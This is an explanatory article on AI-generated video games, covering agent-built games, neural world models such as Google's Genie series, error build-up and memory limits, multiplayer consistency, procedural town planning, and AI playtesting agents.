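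A second Fable 5.2 shooter, inspired by *Gears of War*, came from a three-line prompt. TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 cria shooter inspirado em Gears of War* (2026) puts its reported use at 8.63 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Fikar's figure for *Saltline* is about three million. The two counts may not cover the same things, since an agent constantly rereads its own files, but they suggest that the length of a prompt is a poor guide to how many tokens a game will take.

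The studio Playco kept people more involved. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside Playbot, a development tool connected to a game engine, to turn one grey-box base into three playable prototypes with different themes. Studios already work in a similar way with blockouts. OpenAI published the case as a customer story and did not include a comparison with a team working by hand.

Hobbyists have mostly copied games they know. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* describes the "Gauntlet Loop", a prompting method that the AI investor Matt Shumer developed. People used it with models such as Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek to make playable demos with titles like "Claude of Duty". They needed many rounds of expensive prompting to get anything that looked original, and Axios concluded that current models can really only remake existing games.

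That conclusion is too strong, at least for small games. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison gave Claude Fable 5 a four-year-old idea for a game about thieving raccoons. *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes the result, in which one raccoon collects coins and fish in a back yard. GPT-5.6 Sol made a better game from the same idea, set in a museum, where the player rescues two other raccoons and stacks them up to reach a golden sardine. It also gave every raccoon a giant spherical eyeball floating over its head (Willison, 2026), a fault that anyone looking at the screen would have caught.

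Progress within the year was rapid. Toumbourou (2026), in *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, describes a fighting game that a child designed in drawings, with five heroes and twelve bosses. A first version in June, made with earlier Claude models and a template, wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. In November, Fable 5.2 used the drawings to make a multi-level game, which Toumbourou found a lot of fun.

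These cases come from people who chose to publish them, and people rarely publish failed attempts. None is close to a commercial open world, though *Bayhaven* aims in that direction. It is an open-world crime game with driving, part of Fable52.games' *Fable 5.2 Games*, a collection of 32 browser games. The model is writing it "one autonomous session at a time".

A developer used GPT-6 Astra to build *Void Explorer*, a space game with 2,048 star systems and more than 10,000 planets, some as large as Earth. According to OpenAI's *Building games with Astra* (2026), the game generates planets from seeds, as *No Man's Sky* does, but a model wrote the generator. The agent also modelled the player's ship in Blender, with 193 editable parts, and exported it as 14,968 triangles.

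The developer mainly played the game and reported problems. When a planet almost vanished during a shallow approach, the agent examined the game's state, changed the flight speed and terrain loading, and repeated the same tests. In a simulated descent, it found that the game was requesting pieces of terrain and then discarding them. After the repair, discarded jobs fell from 6,074 to 13. The agent also changed the game to build the visible ground and its collision shape from the same data, so they always match. The planets have no caves or overhangs because the terrain stores only one height for each point on the surface.

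### A town of 500 buildings

Suppose a studio wants the fishing town from earlier, with 440 houses, 54 shops and workshops, and six landmarks, including a church and a lighthouse. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Generative AI could make each building separately. At AssetGen's speed, 500 buildings would take a little over four hours. An artist who spent ten minutes inspecting each one would need another 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Most of the buildings would also be empty shells, since AssetGen removes hidden surfaces.

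A kit needs much less checking. The studio generates eight ground floors, six upper floors and five roofs, and chooses ten colour schemes. These allow 8 × 6 × 5 × 10 = 2,400 different houses. If a program picked combinations at random for 440 houses, about 40 pairs would be identical (440 × 439 ÷ 2 ÷ 2,400), so the program should cross off each combination after using it. Every house would then be unique, but players would still see the same 19 parts. The designers can make more parts for the streets that players use most.

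| Part of the town | Generated once | Varied by a program | Checked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | Town plan and layout rules | Curves, slopes, plot sizes | Whether a newcomer can find the harbour |
| 440 houses | 19 parts, ten colour schemes | Combinations, dirt, damage | Every part and a sample of houses |
| 54 shops and workshops | Six interiors with working doors | Stock, furniture, names | Every interior, by playing in it |
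| Six landmarks | Each one separately | Nothing | All six, near and far |
| Street objects | 100 props, such as nets and crates | Position, angle, wear | Each prop once, then the busiest streets |
| Rules | Scripts for doors, owners and police | Prices, opening hours | Whether events make sense together |

The engine can test all 500 buildings before anyone looks at them. Zhou and colleagues list checks that an engine can run with little computation, including whether objects collide or fall over, whether walking routes connect, and whether a test character can reach a goal. These checks can detect a blocked doorway even when its texture looks realistic. The engine can't test whether the poor quarter feels poor, so a person has to accept or reject it.

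A random sample is a good way to find common faults. If 50 of the 500 buildings have a fault that the automatic tests miss, a tester who visits 30 at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one. If only ten buildings have the fault, the chance falls to 46%. The studio should therefore send a tester to every building that matters to the story.

An AI agent can write automated tests of the pawnshop robbery and run them after every change to the town. A person still has to play the robbery to judge whether the owner's reaction is believable and whether the police arrive too soon.

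## How does a neural network generate a playable world frame by frame?

A neural network that generates a game frame by frame is a world model, meaning that it predicts how an environment changes after an action. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released in autumn 2026, can generate an environment with sound from a single sentence, but a player can walk around in it for only a minute or two.

### Predicting the next picture

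Let x_t be the picture on the screen at step t, and a_t the player's input at that moment. The network has to draw a sample from

p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t, a_1, …, a_t)

which is the probability of each possible next picture, given all the pictures and inputs so far. The program shows the sample to the player, adds it to the history, reads the next key and starts again. At 24 frames a second, a minute of play takes 1,440 rounds.

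The network draws a sample because an average would look wrong. If a police car outside the pawnshop could turn left or right, the average of the two pictures would show two half-transparent cars, while a sample shows one car going one way. But a sample can also contain something nobody asked for. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) includes an outtake in which a ghost appears in a garden while the player is doing nothing.

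*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives a broader definition. Under this definition, the model predicts the next state of the environment as well as the next picture, and when a picture doesn't show the whole state, the model has to infer the rest from the history. Games contain many such hidden facts. For example, a picture of a closed till doesn't show whether the player has already emptied it. A game engine keeps that fact in memory, but a network that works only from pictures has to infer it from earlier frames. If those frames have dropped out of the history, the network may show the till full again.

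### From a key press to a picture

Suppose the player is standing outside the pawnshop and presses W to walk forward. Genie 4 runs in a data centre, so the player's computer first sends the key press there.

The network works on compressed pictures. A 720p picture has 1,280 × 720 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers. If an encoder replaces each block of 8 × 8 pixels with 16 numbers, the picture takes about 230,000 numbers, a twelfth as many. In Genie 2, an encoder compresses the starting picture. The model's predictions are already compressed, so it can use them directly as the history.

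The next step is the prediction. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares parts of the new picture with parts of the earlier ones. The shop's sign should have the same colours as before and look slightly larger, because the player is now closer. The network produces the picture by diffusion, removing noise in steps as 3D generators do for shapes. To make the controls more reliable, Genie 2 also exaggerates the difference that the key press makes:

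v = v₀ + g(v_a − v₀)

The network's output is v_a with the key pressed and v₀ without it. The model uses v₀ + g(v_a − v₀), where g is a number greater than one. If one value is 0.1 without the key and 0.3 with it, g = 2 makes it 0.5, and the step forward becomes more pronounced.

Finally, a decoder turns the compressed picture back into pixels, and the data centre sends it to the player as video. 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Google's guide for developers, puts the whole delay at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection. At 24 frames a second, 5 to 12 frames pass before the player sees the step. Typed instructions, such as "it starts to rain", take one to two seconds to have an effect. If the network connection alone adds more than 150 milliseconds, the controls lag noticeably. These delays are tolerable for a stroll through a town but would ruin most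 shooting or racing games.

### Learning from recorded play

Developers train these networks on video, much of it recorded from games. The training program adds noise to a frame and gives it to the network along with the earlier frames and the player's inputs. The network learns to remove the noise. The original frame serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the doors and walls. After enough examples of players walking into walls and stopping, the network predicts that the view will stop too, although no programmer has written a collision rule.

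Rules learned this way are reliable only in situations that resemble the recordings. In *Scalable Generative Game Engine*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a generated 2D platform game, in which a character jumps between ledges. They found no impossible events, such as passing through a wall, in 5,000 frames sampled from an hour of play. But they report that actions unlike those in the training data can send the character through a wall.

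Parker-Holder and colleagues trained Genie 2 with a causal mask, which stops the network from using later frames to predict earlier ones. A game needs this restriction because its later frames depend on choices the player hasn't made yet. An ordinary video generator can work without it, producing a whole clip at once and adjusting the beginning to suit the end.

The network also needs a record of the player's key presses, which most gameplay video lacks. A team can record its own sessions and save every key press, but this produces far less footage than is available online. It can use those recordings to train a second network to guess each key press from the frames before and after it, then label other people's videos with the guesses. Guessing a key press is easier than predicting what happens next because the second network also receives the later frames.

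The first Genie model, from early 2024, learned from video without action labels, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). In such training, one network takes two successive frames and encodes the change between them as one of a few codes, say eight. Another network takes the earlier frame and the code, and is trained to reconstruct the later frame. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so a useful code has to convey what the earlier frame doesn't already reveal. In a simple game, that is mostly whether the player went left, went right or jumped. Afterwards, a person can try out the codes and assign each one to a key. The method is less reliable when much else in the video is unpredictable, because a code may represent a shaking camera or an enemy's move instead.

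### Why small errors build up

During training, the earlier frames come from real footage, but during play the network generates them itself and may introduce mistakes. If it puts a faint smudge on the pawnshop's window, it uses that smudge when generating the next frame and may turn it into a crack. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that this build-up of errors generally makes it harder to generate a world one frame at a time than to generate an entire video.

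A simple equation shows how much depends on what happens to old errors. Let e_t be the total error at frame t, d the new error that each frame adds, and c the fraction of the old error that carries over:

e_{t+1} = c e_t + d

In a simple model of how errors build up, each frame multiplies the error it inherits by c and adds a new error, d. If c is exactly 1, the error after a minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 times d. If c is 1.005, so that the inherited error grows by half a percent each frame, the total is about 263,000 times d. If c is 0.99, the error levels off at d/(1 − c), or 100 times d. A network that corrects even a little of the error it inherits can therefore run for much longer than one that passes it all on.

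If a network made every frame 0.1% darker than the last, the picture would lose three quarters of its brightness within a minute, though nobody could see the difference between one frame and the next. Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, a help page for the public version of Genie 3, lists "Streams get darker over time" as a known issue. Google doesn't give the cause, but an accumulating error would have this effect.

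A network can be trained to repair errors by adding noise to the earlier frames while still training it to produce a clean next frame, so that it learns not to copy every flaw. Google researchers used this method to train GameNGen, a generated version of the shooter *Doom*. Too much noise teaches the network to ignore small details that it should preserve, such as the price tags in the shop window.

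Another way is to train the network on its own output. The program lets it generate a few seconds of play and then corrects the result. A second network judges whether the clip as a whole looks like real footage. The program can't compare each frame with a recording, because after a few seconds the police car may have turned the other way, which isn't an error. This training is closer to actual play, but slow, because the network has to generate the frames in order.

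Drift remains a problem in the newest models. Google DeepMind warns on its *Genie 4* page that visual details and objects can change over time. This is more noticeable in long sessions, after several complicated text instructions, and when the player moves around a scene.

### From *Doom* to any picture

GameNGen was the best-known early demonstration that a network could stand in for a game engine. Its developers had an automated player play *Doom*, recorded the frames and inputs, and trained a diffusion model on them in 2024. Zeng and colleagues list its speed as just over 20 frames a second at 320 × 240 pixels on a single Google TPU chip. Its developers reported that a predicted frame was about as faithful to the original as a compressed JPEG image. When they showed people short clips of the real and generated games, viewers picked out the real one only slightly more often than chance.

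That test was easier than it sounds because the viewers watched for only a few seconds and didn't play, so they had little opportunity to notice errors such as a door that opened onto the wrong room. Zeng and colleagues add that the picture sometimes blurred when the camera moved quickly. GameNGen also imitated an existing game, and its training data covered that game's levels thoroughly. A studio that wanted to make a new game this way would have had to build the game first to record training data from it.

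The company Decart took a similar approach with Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* that the public could try in late 2024. It runs at 20 frames a second, according to gaga.art's *What is Google Genie?*. Players soon found that the landscape could change when they looked away and back.

Genie 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2024, could start from any single picture, including a photograph or concept art, rather than being limited to one game. A player could then move through the scene with a keyboard and mouse. Given a picture of a robot in a wood, the model had to infer that the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees. Pressing different keys from the same starting picture produced different videos. Most of the published examples last 10 to 20 seconds, and all of them come from the full model, which was too slow to play live. Parker-Holder and colleagues could play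 a faster version in real time, but its pictures were worse.

### Speed against resolution

At 24 frames a second, the system has to finish a picture every 42 milliseconds. If the diffusion process takes 50 steps per picture, the network has to run 1,200 times a second. Developers reduce the number of steps through distillation, in which they train a second network to do in one step what the original does in many. Zeng and colleagues note that recent methods have cut the number from more than 50 to fewer than four. With three steps, the network runs 72 times a second and has 14 milliseconds for each run. The causal mask also saves time. It keeps earlier frames from depending on later ones, so the program can store its intermediate results for the earlier frames and reuse them.

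Higher resolution uses up these savings. If a network divides a picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, a 720 × 480 picture has 1,350 squares and a 1280 × 720 picture has 3,600. The larger picture has less than three times as many pixels, but a transformer that compares every square with every other one has to process about seven times as many pairs.

Zeng and colleagues measured what it took to run a generated 3D racing game at 720 × 480, the resolution of a DVD, on Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips.

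| Setup | Chips | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 1 | 2.1 |
| Combined operations, with less data sent to and from memory | 1 | 4.5 |
| Three chips predict, five decode | 8 | 16.6 |
| Five chips predict, three decode | 8 | 19.4 |
| The same, but skipping some predictions | 8 | 26.4 |

The split between the chips matters because the two jobs have different bottlenecks. Prediction takes a lot of arithmetic, while decoding mostly moves data in and out of memory. The slower of the two sets the speed of the game. Adding chips has diminishing returns, since they have to exchange data. If prediction takes a time α on one chip, and β represents the cost of communication, the time on N chips is

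T(N) = α/N + β(N − 1)/N

As N grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second rises towards β, so the time can't fall below β however many chips are used.

The last improvement in the table comes from running the prediction network less often. While the player holds the steering wheel steady, the program instead extends the most recent movement in a straight line, which skips 35% of the heavy computation. When the player turns sharply, it goes back to the full network.

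Even after this work, one player's game uses eight AI chips and is no sharper than a DVD. The researchers' platform game ran at 48.3 frames a second on a single chip, but it is two-dimensional, has a resolution of only 256 × 256 pixels and needs a much smaller network. An ordinary game engine on a home console draws far more detailed scenes than either.

Zeng and colleagues also report an average delay of 2.7 milliseconds between input and picture. To achieve this, a small network predicts the player's next input so that the system can prepare the picture in advance. The delay is almost zero when the prediction is right, which is about 93% of the time, and they count the other 7% at 38 milliseconds each. But the network is most likely to be wrong when the player does something sudden, such as swerving to avoid a crash, which is also when a delay matters most. The 38 milliseconds is only the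 interval between pictures. Computing one picture takes about 147 milliseconds in total, spread over several chips, so the response to an unexpected swerve is probably slower than the 38 milliseconds they assume.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. It was the first model in the series that people could play in real time at full quality, and it kept a world largely consistent for several minutes. Its visual memory reached back about a minute. If a player left the pawnshop and came back 40 seconds later, the network could use the earlier frames of the shop to draw it again. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency emergent because it arose from training, without a 3D model of the scene. Players could also type instructions to change the weather or add a character.

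The public version was more limited. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced it on 29 January 2026 as a web app for American subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan. The app stopped each world after 60 seconds and left out the typed instructions. Google's help page also lists faults, including slow controls and characters that run backwards until the player presses the spacebar.

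Genie 4 followed in late October 2026, at first for a small group of testers. Google opened it to subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026) and to developers a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). It is Google's first real-time world model with sound, according to Gangwar (*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). Hang Qi, a research engineer at DeepMind, explained in an interview that one model predicts the sound and the picture together (虎嗅网, *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？*, 2026). A footstep can therefore match the surface on the screen without a sound designer linking the two.

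Google's Gemini language models now help plan what happens. A network that only continues the picture may let a kitchen fire burn without consequences. In the Chinese report's example, a planning model can work out that smoke should come next, then the sprinklers, then a reaction from the people in the room. Genie 4 draws the events as they unfold. This makes the plot more sensible, but the plan doesn't fix every object's position, so details can still drift.

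In the comparison below, Genie 2's resolution comes from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, and Genie 4's frame rate comes from 凤凰网. Most of the other figures come from Google.

| | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | 360p | 720p | 720p |
| Speed | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames a second | 24 frames a second |
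| Session length | Up to a minute, usually 10–20 seconds | A few minutes; 60 seconds in the first public version | About a minute, with a reported cap of two |
| Memory | Can redraw some places that have left the view | About a minute | No stated length; details can drift |
| Sound | None | None | Effects, music and speech |
| Typed changes during play | No | Yes, but not in the first public version | Yes |

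Sources differ on how long a Genie 4 session can last. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) reported at the launch that the maximum had doubled from one minute to roughly two. Google DeepMind's own page promises only "around a minute of continuous interaction". Google's documents for developers, as relayed by 凤凰网, probably explain the difference. They cap a session at 120 seconds but state that the picture is most coherent in the first 45 to 90. If so, Google stops the session at two minutes, but one minute is a fairer guide to how long the world stays coherent.

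The time limit hasn't risen steadily from one model to the next, either. In the November update, Google extended Genie 3 sessions in Project Genie to three minutes, so subscribers can now stay longer in a world from the older model. Genie 4 mainly improves realism, sound and control, and keeps the same resolution and frame rate as Genie 3. Developers on the paid plans can run only two to ten sessions at once, which suggests that each session still takes a lot of computing.

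Google DeepMind lists several other weaknesses that Genie 3 also had. Genie 4 has trouble with interactions between several independent characters, which matters for multiplayer games, and it can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Text is often legible only if it was in the original description, so the pawnshop's sign may be unreadable unless the player includes its wording in the prompt.

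Nobody can return to a Genie 4 session after it ends. In Project Genie, players can run the same prompt again, but Google warns that the result may differ, so a prompt can't recreate a world the way a *Minecraft* seed can.

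## What still separates a generated world from a finished open-world game?

A generated town can look finished long before it works as part of a game. A player who robs the pawnshop and comes back twenty hours later should find the window still broken, and a quest that starts there needs an ending the player can reach. If the world is made of assets and code, a game engine can keep the window broken with little extra work, but the world is still hard to make coherent and hard to test. Worlds generated frame by frame have the same problems, and keeping the window broken is also difficult.

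| Requirement | Example | Assets and code in an engine | Frame-by-frame generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A broken window stays broken | The engine stores the fact | The fact can disappear once the frames showing it leave the history |
| Stable rules | Every robbery sets off the alarm | Code applies the same rule each time, bugs included | Likely, with no guarantee |
| Shared state | Two robbers see the same open till | A server holds one copy | The two views often disagree |
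| Sensible geography | The street leads somewhere | Needs a plan for the whole region | Plausible in view, with no map beyond it |
| Completable quests | The stolen watch can always reach its buyer | Needs testing, more with each quest | No record of the player's progress |
| Precise editing | The door gets wider and nothing else changes | A designer edits one object | A new prompt may change the whole street |
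| Testing | A tester repeats last week's robbery | Replay the inputs and read the state | Someone has to judge the pictures |

### Fifty hours of play

Fifty hours of play is 1,500 times as long as a two-minute session, the longest Genie 4 reportedly allows. At 24 frames a second, it comes to 4.32 million frames. Even if each frame were compressed to only 230,000 numbers, at two bytes each, the full history would fill about two terabytes, and the model would have to find the relevant part of it 24 times a second.

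A long game also gives a model more opportunities to lose something. Suppose it has a 1% chance of losing the broken window in any given minute. The window would survive a two-minute demonstration 98% of the time, so few people would notice a problem. Its chance of surviving 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, would be less than one in a trillion. The risk would have to fall to about one in 4,300 per minute for the window to have an even chance of lasting that long.

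An engine avoids the problem because it stores facts and draws the pictures from them. If a player moved or broke 100,000 objects, and each needed 32 bytes for its identity, position and condition, the saved file would be 3.2 megabytes. The engine could restore those objects equally well after two minutes or two months. Many games discard minor changes, such as wrecked cars, but their designers choose which changes to discard.

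World models lose track of places within a minute or so. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), the average memory score of 12 models fell from 65 to 41 as sessions lengthened from 10 to 60 seconds, while their response to the controls stayed fairly stable. Genie 3 came first at every length. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models over 60 to 180 seconds and scored how well each place matched its earlier appearance on later visits, with results from 25 to 80 out of 100. Cosmos 3 came second but carried out only 24% of the camera turns it was given, so its memory was barely tested. All 12 models were poor at continuing processes such as melting or drifting, where the best score was 36. Genie 3 has no score for return visits because its public version stopped after 60 seconds.

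Developers can extend a model's memory by keeping an archive of old frames. Context-as-Memory, a system that Luo and colleagues describe, retrieves the frames whose camera view overlaps most with the new one. Other systems store a 3D reconstruction of the surfaces the player has already seen, which *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists among the main ways to keep long sessions consistent. But an archive grows as long as the player keeps playing, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that any limit on its size means choosing what to discard.

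Even a perfect archive of pictures would leave out facts that no picture shows, such as whether a closed till is empty. Luo and colleagues tested how video models handle such facts, using 50 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair started with the same picture and action but needed different endings because a hidden fact differed. Given the rules, the best of 11 video models produced both correct endings in 32% of the pairs. One video model did so in 92% of the pairs when a separate program kept track of the hidden facts.

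### MultiGen: a map outside the picture

Po, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGen*, applied this division of labour to a generated version of *Doom*. GameNGen, the earlier generated *Doom*, had no record of the game except its most recent frames. MultiGen also keeps a map and the player's position, so the state at step t is

S_t = (M, p_t, o_{t−L+1}, …, o_t)

Here M is the map, a set of points joined by straight walls, which a designer draws from above before play begins. The term p_t is the player's position and direction, and the remaining terms are the last L pictures.

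To produce a frame, the memory module traces rays across the player's field of view and measures the distance to the nearest wall along each one. It passes on the inverse of each distance, which emphasises nearby walls (a wall at two metres gives 0.5 and one at ten metres gives 0.1). The observation module, a diffusion network, uses these numbers, the recent frames and the key press to draw the next frame. The dynamics module, a small transformer, then predicts how far the player has moved and turned, and updates p_t.

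If the designer moves a wall on the map, the distances change and so does the corridor on the screen. The stored layout can't drift, because the program reads the same map for every frame.

Po and colleagues trained this version on more than 10 million frames from 100 procedurally generated maps. They then gave MultiGen and GameNGen the same inputs as the real game and measured how closely their pictures matched the game's over 256 frames. In the first half, GameNGen was slightly more accurate, at 20.2 decibels against 20.1 (higher is better). In the second half, MultiGen led by 18.6 to 17.3, or about a quarter less squared error. The map therefore helped most later on, but the whole test covered only about 13 seconds of play at the system's 20 frames a second.

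In multiplayer, each player has their own copy of the observation and dynamics modules, and all the copies read and update one shared list of positions. If one player walks into another's view, the second player's network uses the list to draw the first in the right place. When a player dies, the program removes their position from the list until they return. Each network draws only one view, so Po and colleagues could train it on recordings from a single player's perspective. Extra players don't slow the game down, but each one needs another Nvidia A100 chip.

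The multiplayer test measured whether opponents appeared when they should, as judged by a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. MultiGen was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a network that generated both players' views together as a split screen. MultiGen drew 65% of the opponents who should have been visible, compared with 45% for the split-screen network. Opponents who go missing about a third of the time would still ruin a shooter. The test also used simulated players on a single map.

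The map contains only walls, so a poster or a small crate may look different when the player returns. Small errors in position can also accumulate. A developer could make the world more reliable by adding the crate to the stored state, then the till and its contents, but somebody would have to define each addition, as with any ordinary game state.

### Two players, one world

Without a shared record, generated views soon contradict each other. *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared generated multiplayer versions of *Minecraft* with the real game in 495 cases. The real game averaged 91.7 out of 100, and the best generated version averaged 21.4. In one test, a player placed or destroyed a block and a second player came back to look at the spot. Both players could see the change in 86% of cases in the real game and in at most 8% in the generated versions. The real game probably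 fell short of 100% because an AI model judged the pictures.

In another test, a building stayed out of both players' sight for 3.5 seconds. No generated system showed the same building afterwards in any of the 20 cases. Xu and colleagues also found that one player's key presses could move the other player's camera.

Many multiplayer models generate all the views together, which takes more computation with each added player. *WorldCast* (2026) has each machine generate its own view and exchange player positions with the others, much as MultiGen does. Other players appeared more than ten times as often as they did with joint generation. *MASS* (2026) goes further by training one network to update a shared state and another to draw each player's view of it. It ran the game *Snake* with 1,024 players for 10,000 steps. *Snake* has very simple rules, but the network learned them from examples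 and can still get them wrong, in which case all the players would see the same mistake.

### Roads, woods and lighthouses

An engine can store a map perfectly even if the map makes no sense. Suppose one generator draws a coast road for the fishing town, a second adds a wood and a third puts a lighthouse on an attractive hill. The road may stop at the trees, and the hill may be two kilometres from the sea. An artist who checked each piece separately would approve all three, because the fault is in how they fit together. The usual automatic scores for generated images don't catch such faults either, and Wu and colleagues note that these scores can't even measure whether a doorway is wide enough to walk through.

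Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *WorldStream*, measured how often separate choices clash. Their system extends a 3D world in square tiles as the player moves, and a model assigns probabilities to the possible contents of each part of a tile. When the program chose the most probable option for each part separately, only 37 of 100 plans satisfied every rule. The plans satisfied the rule for natural habitats 55% of the time, the one for terrain 69% and the one for water 88%. When the program instead searched the same probabilities for the best combination that broke no rules, all 100 plans were valid.

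The plan also has to work at more than one scale. When asked for a city that thins out into countryside, the full system built 250 buildings and 47 roads. Without a regional plan, it built no city. Without information about neighbouring tiles, it built 2,686 buildings, with abrupt edges between the city and open land. Ma and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact counts matter less than the type of failure.

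WorldStream keeps one record of the ground height and road crossing for each shared edge so that neighbouring tiles join up. It deletes the geometry behind the player but keeps the plan, the seeds and any edits, then rebuilds the tile when the player returns. If someone moves a tree, that tree gets its own record while the rest of the wood still comes from a seed. Ma and colleagues didn't separately test the full cycle of editing a place, leaving and returning.

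Users can also edit the world in ordinary language. The system identified the intended change in 76 of 80 requests. Its mistakes were mostly about scope, such as whether an instruction applied to the current area or to land it hadn't generated yet.

*WorldClaw* (2026) relies more on inspection. Its agents build terrain from a colour-coded layout, render it, look for bad transitions or oddly distributed objects, and repair them. Inspection can catch faults that no rule covers, but only if they are visible in the images the agents examine.

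### Quests that multiply

Suppose each quest can be unstarted, under way, finished or failed. Ten quests then have 4¹⁰ possible combinations, or about a million, and an eleventh brings the total to 4.2 million. If the quests share nothing, testers can check each one separately, for a total of 40 states. But quests that share a character, object or place can interfere with each other. For example, one quest may let the player kill a pawnbroker while another requires selling him a watch. A language model can write such quests much faster than people can play them.

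AI agents can now do some playtesting. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, an agent built at Riot Games, the company behind *League of Legends*. Maniar and Banatt told Buddy to "win the game" in an unpublished 3D role-playing game, which could not have been in any model's training data. It succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts across five language models. A typical run with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.69. Buddy mostly read the game's internal state instead of the screen. Its character was also invincible and won every fight instantly, so these runs tested the quests but not the combat.

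Maniar and Banatt also planted a bug in each of 48 quest scenarios. One type of bug let the player destroy an object they would need later. Another made an important item far too rare. An item that drops 0.5% of the time instead of 50% takes 200 tries to get on average instead of two. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 bugs. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and none of its 67 reports proved false, though one was inconclusive. Another AI model, which had access to the source code and the list of planted bugs, judged the reports.

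After a successful run, a coding agent can turn Buddy's actions into a fixed script. One script completed the whole game in 7.6 minutes without a language model. A studio could run it after every change to the game. This may be the most useful result here, because much of testing consists of repeating checks that passed before.

Other automated testers focus on quests with several endings. *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EndWeaver, which uses a language model to plan different routes through a quest. In *Minecraft*, a tester trained by trial and error needed 335,163 steps, and 90% of its successful runs reached the easiest ending. EndWeaver needed 1,413 steps and divided its runs fairly evenly among three endings, though the step count excludes the computation used to run the language model. It did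 less well in fast *StarCraft II* battles, where it completed 81% of runs and rarely reached the hardest ending. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (2026) describes a similar system that turns quest documents into sequences of actions.

Such testers are also used in commercial games. Luo and colleagues describe TITAN, which succeeded in 95 of 100 runs in two online role-playing games and found four previously unknown bugs. Its developers report that it is now used in eight quality-assurance pipelines.

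Even when tests are cheap, the number of combinations multiplies with each connected quest. At $0.69 per test, running every combination of ten connected quests once would cost about $720,000, and twelve quests would cost $11.6 million. If tests became 16 times cheaper, the same budget would cover only two more quests. Designers still have to keep quests from affecting one another, and testers have to choose which combinations to test.

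In a world generated purely frame by frame, a script has no quest record to check. The model also samples each frame at random, so the same inputs can produce different results unless the developer fixes the random numbers. A tester may see the pawnbroker vanish once and never reproduce it.

### Changing a game without breaking it

Studios revise large games constantly before release and often for years afterwards. If each change had a 5% chance of breaking something older without anyone noticing, a game would have a 74% chance of surviving six changes intact and a less than 1% chance of surviving a hundred.

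Luo and colleagues describe two benchmarks that test AI agents on this kind of work. IGMBench consists of 110 modifications to *Minecraft* and *Terraria*, two finished commercial games. The best agent completed 96% of the tasks that change only an object's properties, but 48% of those that change a whole system. Most of the failed modifications compiled and loaded normally, then behaved wrongly in play. In GameXpert-Bench, agents make six rounds of changes to each of 17 small browser games. They were better at adding requested features than at finding hidden faults or keeping older features working.

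Replayable tests like Buddy's can catch much of this damage, but a failed test doesn't always mean a bug. If a designer lets the player jump higher, an old test script may make the character overshoot a ledge, and someone has to decide whether to fix the game or the test.

### Which limits are shrinking

Speed and picture quality are improving quickly. Luo and colleagues describe Streaming-AAA, a model trained only on the game *Genshin Impact* that generates 1080p video at 43 frames a second. Its delay of 198 milliseconds, not counting the network connection, is still long for an action game. Coding and testing agents improve with each new language model, and a studio can swap a better model into Buddy without retraining anything, so scores such as 31 of 48 bugs will probably rise soon.

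Other limits follow from the design. A model that works only from past frames has to infer every hidden fact, and a longer memory improves its guesses but doesn't give it a stored record of the facts. A developer can remove this limit by storing the facts separately, but then the world is no longer generated purely frame by frame. For asset-based worlds, the lasting difficulty is that quests and systems can interact in so many ways. Better agents can test more of these combinations, but each connected quest still multiplies their number.

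### An engine that keeps the state and a network that draws

A hybrid system combines a game engine and a neural network, using each for what it does well. The engine might represent the pawnshop as a plain box with a door, a till and an owner, and the network would draw the bricks, the reflections in the window and the owner's face. In BoxWorld, one of several such systems that Luo and colleagues describe, a coding agent writes the engine from the user's rules, and the engine sends boxes and their properties to a video model. BoxWorld scored 83.9 on its developers' test of whether the right things happened, while the best video model without an engine scored 25.3. Fight World Model divides the work in the same way for *Street Fighter II*, so a designer can change how much damage a punch does without retraining the network.

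This arrangement also limits drift. In PlayGen2, a related system, a network learns to update the state without using the finished pictures, so a visual error in one picture can't alter later states.

The video can still contradict the game state. PROWBench, another test in the survey, checks whether the video shows what the program recorded. Across ten methods, the success rate for interactions ranged from 38% to 73%. If the engine has emptied the till but the video shows it full, the player will try to take money that isn't there. The colour of the shop's door may also change between visits unless the engine stores it.

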